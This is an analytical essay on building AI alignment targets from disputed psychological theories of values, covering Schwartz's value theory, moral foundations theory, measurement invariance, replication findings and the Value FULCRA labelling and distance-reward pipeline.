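# Building AI alignment targets on disputed theories of human values

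## Alignment targets, psychological constructs and replication

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. An alignment target is the description of values or conduct that developers train a model to match. For language models (the systems behind chatbots), it may be a set of written rules, a large collection of human preferences or a list of values. Researchers who want a list of values often take it from psychology, usually from one of two theories. According to moral foundations theory, moral judgement rests on several innate concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, people in all cultures recognize ten values, which form a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Both theories rely heavily on questionnaires, and psychologists dispute parts of both.

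Benevolence is one of Schwartz's ten values, and researchers have already trained models towards it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, wanted a chatbot's advice to reflect the values of the person asking. They used Schwartz's refined list of nineteen values, which splits benevolence into caring and dependability. For each value, they paired an answer that strongly expresses it with one that does not, then trained a small add-on to the model to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, had earlier outlined a method with an explicit reward, but did not run it. In their method, a program scores each answer on all ten values, and the reward increases as those scores get closer to a target. Each method is meant to teach the model to write text that fits a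 particular definition of benevolence.

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines benevolence more narrowly than everyday English does. It limits benevolence to concern for the welfare of people "with whom one is in frequent personal contact", and the items that mark it are helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. Concern for all people and for nature is a separate value, universalism. Under this definition, a model could earn full marks for benevolence while looking after its own user and neglecting everyone else.

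AI papers do not always use "benevolence" in Schwartz's narrow sense. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) describes it as concern for "the welfare of others" but also includes Schwartz's wording about frequent contact. In one Value FULCRA example, a user asks how much hitmen cost. An answer that warns about the law and then addresses people in danger is labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence, but has no label for universalism. Yet the likely victim is a stranger, and Schwartz's table places strangers under universalism. Perhaps the benevolence label came from the marker item "helpful". A model trained on such labels would learn something kinder than Schwartz's benevolence. That may well be an improvement, but Schwartz's evidence about benevolence would no longer be evidence about the alignment target.

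The LessWrong post *new paper on aligning ai with human values* splits alignment into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training the model. A ready-made psychological theory of values saves a lot of labour before training starts. Yao and colleagues complain that the usual formula, "helpful, honest, harmless", and the lists of risks that developers derive from it are unclear and adapt badly to new situations. They argue that a fixed set of basic values lets developers describe a person, a country or a model's answer in the same terms, as a value vector with one number per value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add practical reasons. Schwartz's definitions are explicit enough for a language model to apply as a judge, his circular arrangement of values encodes trade-offs between them, and a validated questionnaire already exists. Values are also supposed to be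 stable across situations, so a user's profile should carry over to questions the user has never asked.

These are sensible reasons. They are also mostly empirical claims about people, and they stand or fall with the measurements behind them.

### From an answer to a construct

Nobody can observe benevolence directly. It is a construct, a quality that researchers infer from answers or behaviour. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), a family of questionnaires built on Schwartz's theory, respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him", and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. The standard account of what happens next is the factor model:

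answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

or, in symbols,

x = τ + λη + ε

Each item has an intercept τ, which is the expected answer from somebody at zero on the construct, and a loading λ, which is how much the expected answer changes when the construct rises by one unit. The person's level on the construct is η. The error ε is everything else that affected this person's answer to this item. Suppose an item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, and the average person is at zero. Somebody one unit above average should answer 4.8. If she ticks 5, the extra 0.2 is error, partly because the scale has no option for 4.8.

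Researchers can't separate these terms from a single answer, so they look at how answers to different items vary together. If errors are unrelated, two items on the same construct should have a covariance of λ₁λ₂ times the variance of η, and items on unrelated constructs should have a covariance of zero. A questionnaire's factor structure is the number of constructs behind its answers and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, a researcher specifies this structure in advance, usually fixes each item's loadings on other constructs at zero, and tests how well the implied covariances match the observed ones. When two constructs correlate almost perfectly, the answers don't support treating them as separate, even if the theory gives them different names.

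So far this describes one group of people. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, set out the three commonly used levels of invariance.

- **Configural:** the same items load on the same constructs in every group. One can say that the groups share the constructs, but not yet compare any numbers.
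- **Metric:** the loadings are equal as well. One can now compare covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients, for example whether a unit of benevolence goes with more volunteering in one country than in another.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal too. Only at this level can one compare the groups' averages on the construct.

The scalar level is needed because a group's average answer, τ + λμ, depends on τ as well as on μ, the group's average on the construct. With equal loadings, the gap between groups A and B is (τ_A − τ_B) + λ(μ_A − μ_B), and only the second term reflects a difference in values. If a translator picks a warmer word, τ rises, and a gap can appear between two populations that value the same things equally.

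Researchers often settle for less than full equality. Under partial invariance, at least two items per construct must have equal parameters across groups, and the others may differ. Approximate invariance lets all the parameters differ slightly if the differences average out to zero. The choice of test can change the results considerably. Cieciuch and colleagues analyzed the same answers from eight countries with both tests, and found scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen refined values with the exact test and for all nineteen with the approximate one.

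Yao and colleagues suggest taking a country's value vector from survey data and using it as the target for a model. Comparing two such vectors means comparing averages, which requires scalar invariance. Individual profiles raise a related problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took PVQ answers from 959 US adults, averaged each person's ratings for each value and then centred the scores on that person's own mean. Centring corrects for a habit of ticking high numbers but not for the items' intercepts, so a value whose items almost everyone finds easy to endorse will score high in almost every profile. The factor model alone can't show whether people consider that value important or its items are just worded in a way that is easy to endorse, because with one group's answers a higher intercept can be offset by a lower group average on the construct.

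Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when irrelevant details change. In the factor model, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the construct rather than error. If half of an item's variance comes from error, its reliability is 0.5. Averaging three such items with unrelated errors raises reliability to 0.75, which is one reason questionnaires ask what seems like the same question several times.

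Validity is whether the scores mean what the researcher takes them to mean. The equation doesn't guarantee this, because η stands for whatever makes the answers correlate, and the researcher's name for it is a hypothesis. Answers to items about caring for friends might correlate because some people are kinder than others, or because some people care more about looking kind, and reliability could be high in both cases. Ecological validity is the narrower question of how far a test score agrees with behaviour in realistic tasks.

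Programs that assign values to text need both properties too, because their labelling errors add to any error in the questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a correlation of 0.48 between their automatic rater's scores and human readers' scores for how strongly an answer expressed a value. Yao and colleagues trained five evaluators, which labelled benevolence correctly in 55 to 69% of test cases. These were among their worst results for any value, though the best evaluator reached 83% overall.

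### Three weaknesses that people confuse

The complaint that "the psychology doesn't hold up" can mean at least three things, and they do different damage to a target.

A failed replication may mean that an effect, a relation between things a study measured or manipulated, does not recur when the study is repeated with new data. For example, a study might find that people who score high on benevolence give more to their neighbours. If a repeat of the study doesn't find this, the claim about what benevolence does has lost support, though the measurement of benevolence may still be fine. An AI developer can then no longer count on the target to produce the expected behaviour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh choose Schwartz's values partly because research has linked them to behaviour, and a value profile that predicted little about a person would be a poor guide to advising them.

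When a theory's factor structure is disputed, researchers disagree about which survey items load on which factors, and an alignment target built on the theory may have the wrong number of dimensions. If people's answers about two foundations or values are indistinguishable, labellers and models that must keep the two apart are learning a distinction that came from the theorists. One label may also cover two constructs, in which case a model can raise its score on the label by improving on one construct but not the other.

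When intercepts and loadings differ between groups, researchers cannot compare the groups' scores, even though the structure may be sound within each country. A developer who builds a target from one population's answers might never notice this problem, but one who builds a "Polish" and a "German" model from survey averages could train the models to reproduce a difference that comes from the survey's two translations.

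None of these weaknesses implies the others. An effect can replicate across laboratories on a scale that mixes two constructs, and a questionnaire with a clean factor structure in every sample can still have intercepts that differ between samples. Evidence on one weakness should not substitute for evidence on another, which is an easy mistake to make when "replication" is used to refer to all of them.

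When a test of a theory of values fails, it can also be unclear whether the problem is the theory or the items used to test it. The 21-item PVQ has only two items for most values, and in studies across countries analysts had to merge neighbouring values, reducing the ten to seven. Schwartz and colleagues then wrote a 57-item version with three items per value, one sentence per item instead of two, and wording that always refers to importance. Cieciuch and colleagues report that researchers using this version could separate all nineteen refined values in eight countries, which suggests that much of the earlier difficulty was due to the old questionnaire.

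I'd not push that inference too far.

 

The analysts had left out nine items that loaded poorly in an earlier study. Better items can give a theory a fairer test, but a questionnaire will eventually fit if its makers keep revising it. A better fit therefore supports the theory only when the revised items also fit the answers of people who played no part in the revision.

### What large-scale replication has found

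The best recent figures on effects that do not recur come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, sampling claims from 3,900 papers across the social and behavioural sciences. Some teams reran the original analysis on the original data and reproduced the results at least approximately for 74% of 143 papers. Others gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, who made their own reasonable choices about the analysis and reached the original conclusion about three times in four. Replications in the strict sense, which use new data, succeeded less often.

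In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was a positive result supported by a statistical test. The teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and either collected new data or found existing data that the original study had not used. Their samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one.

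Replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper, which keeps papers with many claims from dominating. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of the correlation, which is the share of variance two variables have in common, therefore fell from about 6% to 1%. Psychology was typical, with 49.0% of 58 papers replicating.

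Some of this shrinkage was inevitable. When researchers select only positive results, they include some that were inflated by chance, and those effects tend to be smaller when the study is repeated. Cost and feasibility also affected which replications went ahead, so the 164 papers are not a random sample. Because "replicated" has no single definition, Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *there are 13 ways to analyse* (2026), a post on the blog of the psychologist Daniël Lakens, objects that a replication should address the original study's question, not a new statistical one. On that reasoning, the natural measure for a project that planned its studies around significance tests is the significance test, which gave a rate of 49%.

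In a September 2026 reanalysis, *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined how well the measures work at SCORE's sample sizes. They concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a verdict. The problem is worst when the true effect is small or zero. The 99.6% chance of detection assumed an effect as large as the original estimate, and the original estimates were probably too high. If the true correlation is 0.10, a rough calculation suggests that a replication with 556 participants, the median in their data, has about a one in three chance of missing significance.

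Van Aert and colleagues therefore estimated the size of each effect from both studies together. One method compares the probabilities of four candidate correlations (0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and corrects for the fact that the original result was significant. No candidate reached a probability of 75% for 22.7% of the pairs overall and 36.6% of those in psychology, where the original samples were small. Another method, which also corrects for the selection of significant results, rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 72.9% of pairs overall and 64.1% in psychology. Many of the effects are probably real but much smaller than first reported, and for a good number it is not yet known whether they are real, so SCORE should not be read as showing that half of psychology is false.

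SCORE tested published claims, but it did not check the factor structure of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or the invariance of the PVQ. Its 49% replication rate is therefore not the probability that the theory behind either questionnaire is true. The rate does give a starting expectation to anyone who takes a finding from a journal of that period, for instance that a certain value predicts a certain behaviour, and builds on it without checking it. Even a successful replication would not show that the measure is sound, because, as Tyner and colleagues warn, an original study and its replication may share faulty measures and so produce the same misleading result.

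### The call to replicate before use

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, proposed a systematic effort to identify and replicate the key findings behind our understanding of human values. The effort was meant to help future AI systems that learn what people value by observing their behavior. Such a system needs an initial guess about the structure of human values, and a better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes along the way. Psychology and neuroscience could supply that guess, but those fields had just gone through a run of failed replications, so Sarma and colleagues wanted the findings tested first.

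Because nobody can replicate everything, Sarma and colleagues suggested concentrating on "linchpin" results, those that would raise or lower confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate candidates on an open, wiki-style list and debate them until they agreed on priorities. The paper's examples come mostly from the science of emotion, such as the dispute over whether emotions are innate programs or constructions of social inference. They don't include moral foundations theory or Schwartz's values. Sarma and colleagues also recognized that replication would suit only some of the relevant research, since parts of it consist of rival frameworks rather than clear-cut findings that could be tested again.

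It is not established whether anyone took up the proposal in that form. SCORE has the scale they hoped for, but it sampled across the social sciences and did not select claims for their importance to AI. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) urged machine learning researchers to adopt psychology's reforms, such as registering hypotheses before an experiment, but did not examine the theories that machine learning borrows from psychology. They do pass on a warning from within psychology about a problem that applies to those theories and that more replications won't fix: many psychological theories explain phenomena without making predictions that could fail, so conflicting theories survive side by side.

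Nine years after the proposal, Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe Schwartz's refined theory as validated across cultures and shown to predict behaviour, and they cite only works by Schwartz as support.

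## How a theory of values becomes a training target

Before a theory of values can be used in training, someone has to turn the theory into labels for text, the labels into a score, and the score into a reward. The theory determines only some of the decisions this requires. Value FULCRA, published in 2023 by Yao and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, describes the whole process in enough detail to follow step by step. The models they used are long outdated, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh still used several of the same steps in 2026.

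### From ten values to 5,000 labelled answers

The first step is to choose a theory. Yao and colleagues considered moral foundations theory and the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, but judged that both deal mainly with morality and leave out much of what people value. They preferred Schwartz's theory because it is more general. This choice affects what a model can get credit for, because Schwartz's theory has categories for achievement and hedonism and moral foundations theory does not.

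To get text to label, they then sampled 2,500 questions that testers had written to provoke chatbots into harmful answers, and took two answers to each from BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers by various open models. All 5,000 answers therefore respond to questions with some link to a safety risk.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did most of the labelling. It used concrete items, each belonging to one of the ten values, such as privacy (self-direction) and family security (security). Yao and colleagues report 58 items but list only 54 in the appendix prompts, because they dropped those with no clear link to one value. An item gets +1 if the answer supports it, −1 if the answer opposes it and 0 if there is no obvious connection. Yao and colleagues then converted the item labels into labels for the ten values, but they give no rule for answers that support one item of a value and oppose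 another.

One example in the prompts shows how much interpretation this involves. A user asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and the chatbot explains how. The model annotation marks the answer as opposed to independence, freedom of action and privacy, which seems fair. It also marks family security as "of supreme importance", although the chatbot never mentions safety. A parent who only wanted control would have received the same instructions. The labeller here infers a motive from the topic, whereas people who fill in a questionnaire at least report on their own values.

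The phrase "of supreme importance" comes from the answer scale of the Schwartz Value Survey, which predates the PVQ. The prompts offered GPT-4 three degrees of support for each item, but the dataset keeps only +1. The loss matters because in Schwartz's theory people differ mainly in how much importance they give to each value.

To reduce random variation, Yao and colleagues ran five different prompts on every answer and took a majority vote. One prompt asked for all the items at once, another went through them one by one, and a third told GPT-4 to act as an expert in psychology and sociology. Where the five results disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision. (The printed formula for "consistency" is zero when all five results match, so the rule of sending scores below 0.6 to the humans makes sense only if the scale is reversed.)

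GPT-4 and the three humans each labelled the same 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4's agreement with itself across prompts was about 0.65 for the items and 0.72 for the ten values, similar to or better than the agreement among the humans. This is decent evidence that GPT-4's labels are reliable, but the evidence that they are valid is weaker. Yao and colleagues report that the humans found many of the labels reasonable, and that they agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. But people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right.

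### The evaluator

Developers need scores for huge numbers of answers during training, so Yao and colleagues trained smaller models, called value evaluators, to predict the labels. An evaluator reads the definition of one value together with a question and an answer, and outputs −1, 0 or +1. Running it once for each of the ten values produces the whole value vector. The researchers used 80% of the data for training and held back 10% for testing.

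The best evaluator, built on Meta's Llama 2, had an overall accuracy of 83%, which is a plain average over ten values that vary widely in difficulty. It reached 94% on both stimulation and hedonism, but these values rarely come up in answers to such questions, so an evaluator can score well on them by predicting "no connection" nearly every time. Accuracy was lower on conformity (77%), security (72%) and benevolence (63%), which are among the values that best separate safe answers from unsafe ones. If errors on different values were unrelated, all ten labels would be right for only about one answer in seven. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but a reward based on all ten labels will often contain at least one mistake.

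Yao and colleagues also ran the evaluator on new answers from five chatbots. It ranked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 highest and Vicuna, an open model, last, as did an existing reward model and a safety check by ChatGPT. That suggests the evaluator can detect harmful answers. But it provides little evidence about whether the ten values are the right way to describe those answers, since the other two methods each produced the same ranking using a single number.

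### Distance as a reward

Yao and colleagues do not give a formula for the distance between an answer's value vector and the target. The obvious choice is ordinary straight-line distance:

d(v, t) = √[(v₁ − t₁)² + (v₂ − t₂)² + … + (v₁₀ − t₁₀)²]

Here v is the answer's vector, t is the target, and the reward is −d, so a closer answer earns more.

Answer A to Yao and colleagues' question about the cost of hitmen warns about the law. Answer B quotes a price range and lists possible extras, such as poison. Yao and colleagues observe that most safe answers in their data support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, so a developer might set those four values to +1 and the rest to 0.

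| Value | Answer A | Answer B | Target | Squared gap, A | Squared gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Power | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conformity | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| Benevolence | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
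| Universalism | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | | | **1** | **11** |
| **Distance** | | | | **1.00** | **3.32** |

Answer A earns −1 and answer B earns −3.32, so training would push the model towards A. So far, so good.

The same arithmetic would also reward a model for needless moralizing. Answer B is labelled +1 for achievement, apparently because it does what the user asked, although Schwartz defines achievement as personal success through showing competence. By that standard, a correct recipe for boiling an egg would get +1 for achievement and 0 for everything else, which puts it √5, or about 2.24, from the target. Adding a warning about hot water would get +1 for security and reduce the distance to 2. A sentence about cooking an egg for a friend might reduce it further.

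This happens because the target describes what somebody cares about in general, while the vector describes a single answer, and most answers have nothing to do with most values. A developer could compare the target with the average vector over many answers, or count only the values that a question raises, but the 2023 outline does neither.

Straight-line distance also ignores Schwartz's circle. If the evaluator had labelled answer A +1 for tradition instead of conformity, its neighbour in the theory, the distance would have risen from 1 to √3. It would also have been √3 if the label had gone to stimulation, which lies on the opposite side of the circle. This reward therefore hardly depends on whether the ten values form a circle. It does depend on their being distinct, because it would count one concern twice if security and conformity were the same thing.

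In its 2024 conference paper, the group named the approach BaseAlign, enlarged the dataset to 20,000 labelled answers and added alignment experiments. BaseAlign outperformed the comparison methods while using less data. Such a result can show that the reward works as a training signal, but showing that Schwartz's ten values are the reason would require comparing them with a different list of about the same length, labelled equally carefully.

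### Where the target comes from

Yao and colleagues suggest taking a target from experts, a country's survey averages or one user's questionnaire. This choice makes their approach flexible, as they say, but each source relies on different parts of the theory being true.

If experts write the target, it depends least on the theory. The ten values must cover most of what matters and be distinct enough that scoring +1 on one and 0 on another makes sense. The target uses no questionnaire scores, so measurement invariance is irrelevant. But the theory doesn't help the experts decide which values deserve a +1, because it describes what people value, not what they or a chatbot should value. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) make this objection to much of the research on morality in language technology. They point out that many people thinking something is right does not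 make it right, so a developer who turns observations about people's morals into judgements needs a further ethical argument.

A national target makes that step easier to miss, because survey data seem to supply the answer. Yao and colleagues suggest using the European Social Survey. This approach requires people in each country to organize their values in the same ten groups, and comparing two countries' targets also requires scalar invariance. The survey uses the 21-item PVQ, and analyses comparing countries with it supported only seven groups, so a target with ten numbers would be more detailed than those analyses justify.

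An alignment target built for one user depends on that user's values being stable enough to carry over to new situations. Comparability between countries matters less for this kind of target, but measurement error matters more, because it partly averages out over thousands of respondents but not over one person's answers to a few survey items.

Either survey route also requires converting survey ratings into the scores used for labelled text, and Yao and colleagues do not describe how to do this. A respondent to the PVQ rates every item, whereas most values in a labelled text score zero because the topic doesn't touch them. A low rating means that a value matters little to a person, while a zero means that the text, such as an answer about eggs, has no connection with the value. It is therefore unclear whether a rating of 3 out of 6 should become 0, −1 or something in between.

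All three sources share a deeper assumption, that "benevolence" means the same thing when a person has it and when a text expresses it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct equivalence and treats it as a particularly fundamental concern when researchers apply human tests to language models. Even strong evidence that people's questionnaire answers fit Schwartz's theory doesn't show that the assumption holds, because that evidence comes from people rating themselves and not from GPT-4 rating chatbots.

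*Survey-to-Behavior* also starts from value surveys, but it fine-tuned models directly on answers to survey questions covering 20 values, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. This method needs no value vectors for texts and no distance calculation. Because the questionnaire becomes the training data, the model is trained directly on any badly worded items.

### How common the borrowing is

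Vida and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology, which they found through keyword searches in January 2023. Of these, 49 were based on moral foundations theory. Six used Schwartz's theory, sometimes alongside another, and one used Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. By comparison, 26 papers mentioned at least one of the main families of ethical theory in philosophy, and only 16 of those went into detail. In all, 66.3% of the papers did not define their terms.

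These figures are probably too low for Schwartz, since most of the search terms were words like "moral" and "ethics" and his theory covers much besides morality. They also mostly count papers about detecting values in text rather than training models to have them. The largest group, 24 papers, was about predicting moral values from text, while only four papers were about aligning models with moral values. But the papers on detecting values produce datasets and word lists that others reuse. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words for each foundation, appeared in 35 of the 92 papers.

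In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 well-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences in place of values, typically a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

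The exact percentages are uncertain. Two members of the team read each paper, and they agreed on whether it defined values 75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance when most answers are "no" (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Smart and colleagues also built their sample from papers that cited four well-known papers on learning from human preferences or feedback, so preferences were likely to dominate. I still think the broad finding holds, that most of this research has no explicit theory of values. Another review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), covered 172 papers and built its account of value alignment from the papers themselves, a method it describes as suitable where no prior theory has emerged.

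Psychological theories are common in research on moral language and much rarer in mainstream alignment training. Yao and colleagues were trying to fix the vagueness that Smart and colleagues criticize. A paper that names and defines its ten values gives critics something to check, which most of the 94 papers do not.

### How AI papers describe the theories

Researchers who borrow a theory from psychology usually have to summarize it in a paragraph, and these summaries tend to be more confident than the research behind them. Yao and colleagues write of values that social scientists have "extensively studied and globally validated", and they give "global validation" as a reason for choosing Schwartz's theory. They also describe its ten values as universal. Schwartz's theory does say this, but as a hypothesis about people, whereas Yao and colleagues present it as a property of their product.

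Yao and colleagues don't specify whether "validated" refers to the factor structure, comparisons between countries or the prediction of behaviour. They cite two works to show that economists and political scientists have widely applied Schwartz's theory, but one, a study of managerial success, dates from 1985, seven years before the earliest work by Schwartz in their reference list.

Kirgis (2025) makes a more consequential mistake about moral foundations theory. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, which compares language models' moral judgements with those of Americans, says that the theory "uses a factor analysis to decompose our moral intuitions" into stable values. In fact, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph drew up the first list of foundations in 2004 by looking for concerns that recurred in earlier work in anthropology, psychology and the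 study of primates. Kirgis's own summary dates the five foundations to 2009 and the questionnaire used to measure them to 2011. Factor analysis was later used to test whether people's answers fell into the groups that the theorists had already proposed.

It matters to anyone choosing an alignment target that the list of foundations came before the factor analysis. If factor analysis had produced the foundations, their number would at least reflect a pattern in some data. Because the list came first, the data might not support it. Whether they do is an open question that a reader of Kirgis's summary wouldn't know to ask. His error doesn't affect his comparisons between models and people, because they use average ratings of short scenarios and don't depend on where the categories came from.

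Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to several models, prompting them to answer as people from 19 cultural contexts. He lists its six foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, but the MFQ-2 measures care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. "Sanctity" is another name for purity, but the other differences are substantive. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality because wanting equal shares and wanting people to get what they have earned are different concerns, and it does not include liberty. Münker also calls the questionnaire "extensively validated", though it had been published only two years earlier.

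His main results don't depend on the names either, since he measured the overall gap between models' and people's answers and tested the items one at a time. But the names could mislead a developer who built a target from his list. The target would have one number for fairness, though the questionnaire has two that can point in opposite directions, and one for liberty, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

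Critics of the borrowing also make this kind of mistake. Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic", meaning that it recognizes only one basic kind of value, on the grounds that people resolve conflicts between values by ranking them. But the ten values remain distinct when people rank them. The description fits the distance reward much better, because that reward reduces the ten values to a single number.

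## The test record of moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory combines at least five claims, though AI papers often summarize it as a single finding. The claims are that people have several distinct moral concerns; that these concerns are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity; that they are innate, meaning that evolution has prepared children to acquire them; that they occur in all cultures; and that liberals rest their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give all five similar weight. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, morality could have several parts other than these five, and liberals and conservatives could score differently whether their concerns were innate or adopted from their party.

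The theory's founders are more cautious about some of this than the papers that cite them. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) repeats five criteria for a foundation. People must commonly invoke it when they judge others, react quickly and emotionally when it is violated, and do so in many cultures, though not necessarily all. There must also be evidence of innate preparation and an existing evolutionary explanation. The paper adds that the founders have always insisted that morality is plural, not that the number of foundations is fixed. That is reasonable, but it makes the list hard to refute, because the founders can revise it whenever it fits the data badly.

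### The original questionnaire

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which has 30 scored items. In the relevance half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgment half, they rate how much they agree with a statement. Each foundation has three items in each half.

| Foundation | A relevance item | A judgment item |
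|---|---|---|
| Care | Whether or not someone suffered emotionally | Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue |
| Fairness | Whether or not some people were treated differently than others | Justice is the most important requirement for a society |
| Loyalty | Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn |
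| Purity | Whether or not someone did something disgusting | Chastity is an important and valuable virtue |

Some of these items are as much about politics as morality. Somebody could be fiercely loyal to her friends and feel no pride in her country's history.

The scores are also fairly noisy. Psychologists usually estimate a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the scale's items correlate more strongly, and they usually want at least 0.70. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, list alphas from earlier studies ranging from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, reports the highest alphas, 0.69 to 0.85, from 28,596 visitors to the theorists' own website. These visitors had gone there to explore their own morals and may have read the items with unusual care.

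### Do five factors fit?

Two measures of fit turn up in nearly every test. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares a model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which no two items are related:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

χ² measures the gap between the covariances a model implies and those in the data, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of observed quantities minus the number of parameters the model estimates. A CFI of 0.80 means the model removes 80% of the baseline's misfit. The usual minimum is 0.95. RMSEA is roughly the misfit per degree of freedom and should be no higher than 0.06.

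The MFQ's developers tested it in 2011 on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. A five-factor model fit better than models with fewer factors, but its CFI was poor (0.824) even though its RMSEA was good (0.046). *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tabulates later tests. Five-factor models of the full questionnaire had CFIs between 0.68, among Swedish students, and 0.88, in an Eastern European online sample. None came near 0.95, although five-factor models usually still fit better than two-factor models.

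The short 20-item version did worse when researchers gave it to 8,055 students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries they analyzed, including the United States, the five-factor model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. No real correlation can exceed 1, and an estimate like this often means that a model has more factors than the answers support. The test was hard to pass because it used only four items per foundation, a fixed item order and a few hundred people per country. Even so, Atari and colleagues take the result as evidence that scores may not be comparable across those countries. De Buck and Pauwels (2023) found in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* that a Dutch translation of the same short version also failed to produce the five factors among 1,496 students.

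Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached the opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019). They divided 30 societies into WEIRD ones (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and the rest. The five-factor model fit both groups, with a CFI of 0.94 in each, but the items' loadings differed between them. The questionnaire thus had configural but not metric invariance, so researchers cannot yet compare the two groups' scores. The data came from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, and Muthukrishna, Schimmelpfennig and Spicer criticize how that project divided its samples into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Most of the participants were also from WEIRD societies, so this is a weaker test of universality than "30 societies" suggests.

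### Why researchers count three, five or seven factors

Doğruyol and colleagues used only the 15 relevance items, which probably explains much of their better fit. Haidt observes that some people rate nearly everything as highly relevant. In his website data, all 20 relevance items of an early version had a joint alpha of 0.85, though they were supposed to measure five different things. The 20 judgment items had an alpha of 0.73. When a model includes both formats but no term for format, this rating habit worsens the fit or gets counted as part of the foundations. Testing only one format avoids that problem but still can't separate the habit from moral concern.

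Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, used a model that lets every answer depend on both a foundation and the item's format. Across five samples with 464,229 people, it fit the data much better than the usual model. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. Published correlations based on simple averages of Moral Foundations Questionnaire items may therefore partly reflect how people use rating scales.

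Zakharin and Bates went further and kept adding terms until the fit was good. They developed their model on half of a British sample and confirmed it on the other half, then tested it unchanged on four existing datasets, including samples from the United States, Australia and China. These are the results for the largest of those, 7,130 visitors to the theorists' website:

| Model | Parameters | CFI | RMSEA |
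|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors (care and fairness; the rest) | 91 | 0.750 | 0.078 |
| Five foundations | 100 | 0.813 | 0.069 |
| + two factors for item format | 130 | 0.877 | 0.058 |
| + two broad factors acting directly on the items | 161 | 0.913 | 0.051 |
| + two more foundations | 172 | 0.931 | 0.046 |
| + a factor running from left to right | 202 | 0.955 | 0.039 |
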